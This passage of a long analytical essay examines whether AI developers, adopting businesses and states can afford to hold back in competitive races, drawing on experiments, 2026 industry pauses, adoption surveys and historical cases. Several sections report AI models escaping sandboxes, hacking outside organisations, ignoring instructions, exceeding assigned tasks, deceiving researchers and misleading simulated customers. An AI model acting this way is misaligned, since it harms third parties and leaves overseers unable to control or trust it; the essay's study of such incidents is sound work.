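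In the sales task, the models probably did not have to become less honest to win. Llama's share of wins rose by almost six points, while its share of misleading pitches rose by about a third of a point. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, the extra misleading pitches can explain only a small part of the gain, and a company that filtered them out would have kept nearly all of its advantage. In the other two tasks, unwanted content increased enough to account for much more of the gain, so staying honest might mean giving up more of it. El and Zou did not train a model to win while staying honest, which would have directly measured how much honesty reduces a model's wins. They suggest this as future work and note that real audiences, unlike simulated ones, can check claims and punish a seller who makes things up.

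An earlier study, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource by fishing in a common lake or grazing animals on a common pasture. Most of the models soon used up the resource, and even the best sustained it in only about half of the runs. They did better when they could talk to each other, and also when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. Glover thought "what if everyone said that?" was a weak reply to a scientist whose replacement was already waiting, but the question seems to help when the others have yet to decide what to do. The study tested models from 2024, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current systems.

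### People who play at running the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI in which people act as AI companies and governments. The facilitators found that races between the players destabilised the simulated world, and that avoiding a catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation.

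These exercises include features the chip game leaves out, such as rivalry, secrecy, and companies whose interests conflict with those of their own governments. But they are not controlled experiments, and their designers decided how dangerous racing would be. When players race and end badly, the result partly reflects the designers' assumptions. The exercises are more useful for showing how a promising agreement might fail than for estimating how often real companies would hold back.

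## What has happened when AI developers held back

Several AI developers have held back even though, unlike students in a laboratory, they can take each other's customers. They withheld finished models before 2023, and in the second half of 2026 they paused or postponed training and cancelled a release, mostly after their own systems had got out of control in tests.

### Models withheld before ChatGPT

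In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's restraint therefore kept such a model from the public for only about six months. Holding back did OpenAI no obvious harm, since Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company that July. But OpenAI had almost nothing to sell in 2019, so it had few customers to lose.

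Google and Anthropic both withheld chatbots that they could have turned into products. Google presented a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not turn it into a public chatbot. Two of its researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left to found a rival, Character.AI. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of March 2023 both companies had opened their own chatbots. Anthropic said it released Claude because the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

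This is what the futility argument predicts. Once ChatGPT was available, withholding Claude kept very little from the world, and Anthropic stopped doing it.

OpenAI gained a large lead with the public while Google and Anthropic waited, but neither company fell behind for good. Google also reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer back. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its overall index, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Google could pay for the delay out of its advertising business. Anthropic had no such business and depended on investors, so its case is stronger evidence that a developer could wait and still compete.

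### Pledges with a way out

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling the dangers of its own models, in 2023. The company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026, it adopted version 3.0 and dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

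That is a stronger claim than saying that holding back would make no difference. In terms of Parfit's landscape, Anthropic placed itself on a lower peak, where moving alone makes things worse. It may be right, depending on how much less careful its rivals are. But in a close race, a rule that excuses any company without a significant lead excuses every company. Three companies were within five points of each other on the November index, so if all three had followed this rule, each could have used those scores to justify carrying on.

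Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

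OpenAI's clause works in the opposite way to a conditional pledge. It binds the company from the start, and a rival's conduct can release it. The conditions limit how far the company can lower its standards. But if several companies had similar clauses, one reckless developer could still lead them all to lower their standards, each to a level slightly above that of the company before it.

The clause also depends on OpenAI knowing what its rivals are doing. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company said in a statement of 30 November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It might therefore relax its safeguards based on a mistaken belief about a competitor.

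Companies can also keep only part of a pledge. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits both with letting evaluators in but thinks they have not given them the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

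### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled model

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

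The pause did not keep new products from customers for long. Less than four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and so many people were using it that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also describes a staff meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

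Around 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

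OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused to match OpenAI might have unknowingly waited three weeks longer than OpenAI. Outsiders could not be sure of the fixes either. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review, and said they had not verified the fixes.

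OpenAI kept selling models while training was paused, and released two smaller ones, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. But on 28 September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and which was supposed to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, gone beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more mildly that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*).

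The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI's customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have appeared. Meanwhile, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on Artificial Analysis's index while costing less at launch. OpenAI then priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below its predecessor.

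This sequence does not show that holding back caused OpenAI to lose ground. Anthropic and Google must have been working on their models well before OpenAI cancelled its own, and would probably have released them anyway. OpenAI may also have lowered its price because the new model does the same work with less computing power.

### A delay without an incident

Anthropic first held back in 2026 also after an accident. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, it reported that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several similar episodes. That summer, Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its training environments. Meta delayed one of its Muse models in 2026, and disclosed on 5 August that Muse had hacked another company during a test.

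On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws he was proposing. He said no incident had prompted it, and that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect its model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The company also planned to move more than 100 technical employees away from making models more capable, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Its existing models stayed on sale, but it paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced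 AI models to improve safety*.

This delay was still in effect in early December 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and said the delay might grow longer.

Anthropic's CEO also announced that whenever the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as a small step towards preventing AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance.

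Like the review panel's delay, this wait recurs with every new model, so it slows Anthropic more as development speeds up. If each generation took ten weeks to develop and had to wait for the one before, two more weeks would slow Anthropic to five-sixths of the speed of a rival that didn't wait. If development took two weeks, the same rule would halve its speed. These figures overstate the slowdown, since researchers can keep using the older model during the wait. But people would most want the extra time when development was fastest, which is also when waiting would slow Anthropic most.

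### What the delays cost

Both companies say holding back hurt them. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but neither gave a figure. Reports of the companies' latest revenue rest on unnamed sources. Even exact revenue figures would not isolate the effect of the pauses, because new products, prices and demand also affect revenue.

Investors' response is also inconclusive. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, but AI shares in general were falling, so the drop is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. The listing does show that a company with a public reputation for caution could raise an enormous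 sum.

The index allows a rough estimate of how much capability a developer loses by delaying. On the same version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 and its successor 62, so OpenAI's flagship gained about five points in ten or eleven weeks. At that rate, an 11-day delay loses less than one point and a six-week delay almost three, about the size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in November. A six-week delay could therefore lose a company first place without leaving it far behind. This estimate rests on only two releases, though, and the effect of postponing pretraining appears only months later, when the finished model would have come out.

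A company that can't serve all its customers also loses less by holding back. OpenAI was already turning away business when it closed its $200 plan to new subscribers in September. A better model might have attracted more demand than the company's computers could handle, and pausing training may free computing power for paying users. A developer with idle computers and impatient investors would have had a harder choice.

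### Whose interest the restraint served

Holding back can benefit a company as well as the public. A developer whose agents break into other organisations may face lawsuits, investigations and lost contracts. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The table compares the benefits of avoiding such consequences with what the company gives up commercially.

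| Case | What the company stood to gain | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A reputation for care | Very little, as it had almost no sales |
| Google's chatbot, before 2023 | Less risk of embarrassment and of disturbing its search business | First place in a new market |
| Claude, 2022 | Time for safety research, a reputation for care | First place in a new market |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Control of its own agents, less legal risk | Two weeks of some training, then 11 days |
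| Anthropic's halts, summer 2026 | Control of its own agents, less legal risk | Some testing and training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No blame for a flagship that exceeded its instructions | Several weeks with an older flagship |
| Anthropic's delay, from November 2026 | Better protection against theft, a reputation for care | At least six weeks on its next model |

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence against the gradual stories, which all allow for a company responding to an accident that threatens its own business, as an airline does when it grounds its planes after a crash. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a little stronger as evidence, because OpenAI gave up a model that was more capable than anything it was selling. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel it, since businesses don't want software that misreports its own work.

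In the stories, competition defeats the kind of restraint that protects everyone and that rivals can exploit. Anthropic's decision not to sell Claude in 2022 comes closest to that kind, since no accident had forced the decision and Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. The delay of November 2026 is the next closest, because although Anthropic gains something from better security, it could have improved security without postponing its next model.

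Amodei argues that such sacrifices bring benefits that partly offset them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is one of Glover's side effects. Altman made a related case in September, saying that a shift towards safety would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). If they are right, holding back hurts a company's competitive position less than the lost training time suggests.

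But both men have an interest in saying so. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into a decision by pressures that are not obvious.

### How much room developers have

These companies were able to hold back, since they did. None of them went under, so a delay of a few weeks does not ruin a leading company, and Anthropic survived holding Claude back for most of a year. There is more support for the claim that holding back is futile. Other people reproduced GPT-2, OpenAI released a chatbot when Google and Anthropic would not, and customers without GPT-6.1 Astra could use strong models from two rivals.

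Even there, rivals may not have fully replaced what OpenAI withheld, since nobody has shown that Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon deceives its testers as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did. If neither does, OpenAI kept a danger off the market that its rivals' models did not introduce.

This record could mean that developers are freer to hold back than they say. In February, Anthropic argued that a careful company that stopped alone could make the world less safe, but in November it postponed its next model on its own. It led the index at the time, so the delay is consistent with its new policy, but its lead was only three points. If a lead that small is enough to allow a six-week delay, the other leading companies can probably delay that long too.

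On the opposite reading, short pauses by leading developers prove little about long ones. Customers barely notice an 11-day pause, investors expect work to resume, and the company keeps earning from its existing models. At the rate of OpenAI's last two flagships, a six-month pause would mean forgoing about twelve points of progress, more than twice the gap between first and third place in November. No leading developer has tried a pause that long since ChatGPT's release. Amodei himself calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

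The second reading fits the evidence better for the gradual stories, because they are about restraint that lasts for years. They are also largely about adopters, and a company that uses AI to run a warehouse has neither Anthropic's investors nor its influence. But the record undermines the developers' excuse that any delay would ruin them.

The companies now say that it is hard to hold back alone. OpenAI's November statement argues that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from falling behind. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before any frontier company uses a much more capable model to build the next one, while Anthropic on its own has agreed to wait 14 days. Part of that difference may be ordinary caution about an untested rule, but the rest gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a leading developer will accept if its rivals have to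 accept it too.

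## What has happened to companies and states that held back from using a technology

Evidence on what companies and states lose by holding back from a technology comes from business surveys, Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT, and the cases of peoples who lacked certain weapons and one great power that gave some up.

### Most businesses still do without AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. In November 2025 it widened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so the older and newer figures are not comparable (Federal Reserve, 2026). On the new question, 17.3% of businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% around the end of September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Businesses predicted the increase fairly well, with between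 20% and 23% expecting to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Large companies are much more likely to use AI than smaller ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the October data and put use at 40.7% among companies with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. Even companies that use AI tend to use it narrowly, and 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions in the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

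Some surveys of small businesses show much higher use, partly because their questions and respondents differ. In one survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. About 74% had no formal policy on how their employees may use it, so many owners are probably handing tasks to AI without deciding how much to hand over.

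According to the Census figures, about three-quarters of American businesses do not use AI, and they have stayed in business. But few of them are holding back on principle, since many have little use for it yet. The surveys also measure only whether companies use AI as a tool, which is a milder matter than what happens in the stories, where a company with a weekly review panel may use AI everywhere and still keep people in charge of it.

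### What the adopters have gained

Companies have expanded their use of AI faster than their profits from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who said AI had contributed anything to their company's operating profit stayed at 37%. Eight in ten said AI had made them personally more productive.

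Research on programmers suggests where some of the gain disappears. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

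| What the developer produces | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

People still have to review the changes and decide what to publish, and they have not become 17 times faster at this. Customers are another limit. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months.

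A company can lose a lot by not adopting AI even if the companies that adopt it become no more profitable. Suppose ten companies each make a product for $95 and sell it for $100. Nine of them adopt AI, which cuts their costs to $85, and competition then pushes the price down to $90. Those nine still earn $5 per sale, but the tenth, whose costs are still $95, now loses $5 per sale.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters would be more direct, but the available comparisons can't separate cause from effect. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that revenue grew in 2025 at 68% of small businesses that used AI often and at 37% of those that used it rarely or never. Revenue fell at about 9% of the first group and 21% of the second. Well-run companies may be quicker to try new tools, and PYMNTS acknowledges that the figures don't show that AI caused the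 growth. Holding back can also attract some customers. In the same survey, 23% of businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work.

### How far behind a company can be and still survive

Economists knew long before AI that companies in the same industry differ greatly in productivity. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011). Within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one.

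By that standard, making 30% more software releases would not necessarily drive a competitor out of business. Many manufacturers already survive with a bigger disadvantage, though software is a different business and the number of releases is only a rough measure of output.

However, the gap between the best and worst plants persists partly because the plants at the bottom keep changing. According to the research Syverson reviews, a plant's lead or lag typically shrinks by 20% to 40% a year, which halves it in roughly one and a half to three years. Many lagging plants catch up, and less productive plants are also more likely to close. A company that keeps humans in charge on principle gives up one of the usual ways of catching up. So the large gap shows that a company can be far behind, but not that it can stay far behind for decades.

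How long a company that holds back can last depends on how easily its customers can leave. Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which hardens too quickly for trucks to carry it far. Inefficient plants tend to disappear where many plants serve the same area, but they can survive where they have few neighbours. A local plumber who avoids AI has similar protection, while a translation agency that sells over the internet has much less.

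### Fear of falling behind

Executives often act as though holding back already carried a large penalty. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. They reported that only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. Among small businesses that use AI, 78% say that limiting their access would slow their growth and 75% that it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*.

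Both surveys come from organisations with something to gain. IBM sells AI, and the second survey, *Empowering Small Business* (2026), comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that also claims AI is leading to job growth. Three-quarters of these small businesses expect to lose money without AI, yet only 37% of McKinsey's respondents can point to any profit from it. The groups differ, and some of the gap may come from the price effect in the example of the ten companies, but some of it is probably due to fear that the evidence doesn't support.

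The gradual stories can unfold even if companies are wrong to fear falling behind. If every board believes that its rivals are about to pull ahead, all of them will automate. But a board that overestimates the penalty for holding back has more freedom to do so than it thinks. It could keep its review panel in one division for a year and find out what it loses, which would not be safe if the danger were immediate.

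### Why a small penalty could grow

The bottleneck that limits the gains from AI today consists largely of people. Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's work and human effort at each later stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally at some stage, the formula for that stage's output is

output = (½*a*^(−3) + ½*h*^(−3))^(−1/3)

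where *a* is the amount of AI work and *h* the amount of human work, both starting at 1. Doubling *a* raises output by about 21%. Multiplying *a* by a thousand raises it by only 26%, because the human reviewers can't keep up.

A company that insists on keeping those reviewers loses little while every company needs them. Once a rival's AI can also do the reviewing, the ceiling no longer applies to that rival. Its output could then grow in step with *a*, while the company that kept its people would still be limited to 26%. The penalties of 2026 may be modest because no company can yet do without human oversight, so we can't use them to predict how much a company will lose by keeping it once it is optional.

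This example covers a single stage and assumes equal weights, so its figures don't apply to a whole company. Generative AI has also advanced furthest in software, as Demirer and colleagues point out, so the pattern may differ in other fields.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. The block lasted until 28 April, while neighbouring countries kept access. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, worried that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe.

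*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France after Italy banned ChatGPT. It reported that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. However, this figure measured only how often developers with a listed employer published a release, which was rare anyway. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

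The two economists later replaced this draft with a larger study of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, who did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% *more* likely to produce something in the first two working days. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

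The earlier study covered only four working days after the block began. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%. They also found that novices gained the most from ChatGPT, which contradicts the earlier result. The longer period makes their estimate more credible for lasting effects. But they counted new projects, commits and pull requests as productivity, and the later American data show that such activity can rise much more than the amount of finished software.

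Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could most affect lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies lost more, while the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

Work lost during the block can't explain a fall of that size. A company whose shares cost 15 times its annual profit would lose less than 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. If the block caused the fall, investors must have feared a much longer disadvantage, perhaps from further regulation. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest something similar, because the share prices did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

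The block was also incomplete, because developers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network that hid their location. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so the same block might do more damage now.

Italy won concessions from OpenAI before ChatGPT returned to the country. The company added age checks and let people object to the use of their data for training. A medium-sized country, acting alone, had changed how a leading developer treated its users. But these changes required little of OpenAI, and a demand that threatened its business might not have succeeded.

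### Europe postpones its own rules

In version 1c of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, strict countries either loosen their rules or fall behind. The European Union has since delayed some of its AI rules. Its AI Act sets requirements, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

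The European Commission gave two practical reasons for proposing the delay in November 2025. The technical standards companies needed were late, and some countries had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the law. It also presented the change as a way to cut costs and make Europe more competitive. A few months earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause.

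This only partly fits Critch's prediction. The EU postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months but did not abolish them, and the same law added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. In Critch's story, countries loosen their rules after they see others boom. Europe, like the executives, acted on the expectation of a penalty. The duties had not yet applied, so nobody could have measured their economic cost. If the EU postpones the same duties again once the standards are ready, competition will be a better explanation than paperwork.

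### When every chief needed guns

Falling behind a rival can be far more dangerous when the rival has an army. Clarke uses the way Māori tribes acquired muskets as a precedent for AI. The guns made each tribe stronger against its neighbours, but the trade that supplied them gave the British a growing hold on the country.

Muskets gave little advantage at first. In 1807 or 1808, at Moremonui in northern New Zealand, the Ngāti Whātua used traditional weapons to ambush and defeat a Ngāpuhi force that had a few guns. The balance changed after the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika visited England in 1820. On his way home, he stopped in Sydney and traded many of the gifts he had received for muskets. In 1821 he led devastating raids on tribes that had very few.

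Other chiefs then had to get guns quickly. Their people grew potatoes, raised pigs and prepared flax to trade with Europeans for them, work that sometimes badly damaged their health. By the later 1830s, muskets were widespread and one-sided raids had become rarer. Estimates of the dead are often about 20,000, though nobody kept a count.

This resembles a prisoner's dilemma more than a stag hunt. A chief who knew that all his neighbours would go without muskets could still have gained by acquiring some. No authority above the tribes could stop him, and traders had strong reasons to sell. The historian Angela Ballara, in *Taua* (2003), cautions that the wars grew out of older customs and quarrels, so muskets may better explain how large the wars became than why they began.

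The defeated tribes mostly went without muskets because they lived further from the traders or started acquiring them too late, not because they chose to. Many survivors fled, found allies and later returned with guns of their own.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, chose to give up fighting rather than a particular technology, but their restraint was plainly ruinous. In 1835, about 900 Māori from two tribes that musket warfare had helped to displace landed on the islands. The Moriori outnumbered them but decided at a council to keep their ancestral law against killing. The newcomers killed many of them and enslaved the rest. Of perhaps 1,700 Moriori, 101 were left by 1862, although disease also caused many deaths.

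### When the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The country kept only its research on defending against such weapons.

President Nixon's advisers had good reasons to think the United States would lose little by giving up biological weapons. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, which makes them poor battlefield weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons with which to answer any attack. And because biological weapons are comparatively cheap, American advances might mainly have helped poorer countries make their own.

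One side's restraint made a treaty easier to reach. Britain had proposed a ban in 1968, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It took effect in 1975 without a system of inspections.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. It used a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States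 was giving up biological weapons.

American restraint therefore did not lead its main rival to hold back, but it did not ruin the United States either. The Soviet Union could not use its advantage to make demands, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it, and revealing the weapons would have exposed the breach. American nuclear weapons would also have made an attack extremely dangerous.

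AI is much harder for an army to give up than anthrax, a weapon armies hardly wanted, because AI is useful every day in logistics, intelligence and administration.

### How often states disappear

If falling behind regularly destroyed states, many states should have died. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted state deaths in *State Death* (2007). Of 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 lost control of their foreign policy to another state or ceased to exist. Fifty of them, about a quarter of all states, died violently.

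Fazal found that states lying between two rivals were especially vulnerable, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. Weakness alone therefore does not explain which states died. After 1945, violent state deaths became very rare, even though the gaps in wealth and technology between countries remained enormous. Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to uphold.

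So a country that falls behind today will probably still exist in fifty years, but that is only modest comfort. The norm depends on powerful states continuing to support it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested it severely. Fazal also counted only recognised states, which leaves out societies such as the Māori tribes. And a state can keep its seat at the United Nations while foreign companies run its economy, which may be what Critch meant by falling behind "in significance".

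### What makes holding back bearable

The size of a rival's advantage matters less by itself than one might expect. Manufacturers survive with half the productivity of their best competitors, and poor countries survive next to rich ones. The speed at which a rival gains its advantage matters because an actor that held back needs time to change its mind. A tribe that saw its neighbours arming over twenty years had time to find a trader who sold muskets, but the tribes that Hongi Hika attacked in 1821 had only months. If AI adds two percentage points a year to a rival's growth, a cautious state has decades to reconsider, but it may have no chance to do so if AI gives the rival the ability to disable power grids within weeks.

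When one side can use force, even a small or temporary advantage can ruin the other. Hongi Hika had more muskets than his rivals for only a few years, but he could use them to kill people and take captives, and those losses were not undone when his rivals caught up. Companies rarely face anything similar while the law protects their property, unless they depend on a rival for something essential.

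This suggests that states can hold back much more easily in some areas than in others. A country that keeps people in charge of its courts, schools and tax offices mainly spends more money and accepts delays, which a prosperous country could probably do for a long time. But if it also keeps people in charge of its air defences, it may lose a war within hours to a rival whose machines react faster. To hold back there, it would need some other way to deter an attack, as the United States had in 1969, or good reason to believe that its rivals were keeping people in charge too.

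## What agreement would have been needed, and by when

In the gradual stories, states, company boards and AI developers are all caught in the same competition, but each would need a different agreement to get out of it. A country can more safely keep people in charge of its air defences if rival states do the same. The ten boards could keep their review panels if every company in the industry had to have one. A developer could take longer over its next model if two or three others did too.

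| | Developers, on pace | Adopters, on human control | States, on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Three to perhaps ten companies | Every company and public body that could hand decisions to AI | The United States and China, then other states with large data centres or chip factories |
| What each gives up | Some speed in training and releasing models | The savings and speed that come from removing people | Some economic and military advantage, and some secrecy |
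| How others would see cheating | Evaluators inside the companies, computing records, whistleblowers | Audits of who decides and how often people reverse the AI | Satellites, chip records, inspectors, spies |
| Who enforces | A regulator or a court, if the law allows the agreement | Regulators and courts | The states themselves, through trade restrictions or by resuming the race |
| What one hold-out could undo | Most of the delay, if it is close behind the leaders | Little by itself, though it can take business from the others | Everything, if it is the United States or China |

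These agreements would also have different effects. Slower development would only give everyone else more time, because even if developers stopped improving their models tomorrow, companies could still hand over every decision that today's AI can make. A law on human control would protect people's role directly, but obeying it would cost more as AI improved, and foreign companies not bound by it could undercut those that obeyed. An agreement between states could remove that foreign competition.

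Preventing the production web would mainly have required an agreement among adopters, because the danger came from companies whose boards had stopped asking questions. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, states compete as well, so adopters and states would both have to agree. None of the three agreements would correct the misleading measures in the proxy story, though slower development would give people more time to notice them.

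### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

In June 2026, Anthropic came close to a conditional pledge when it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. But its lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal, as Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

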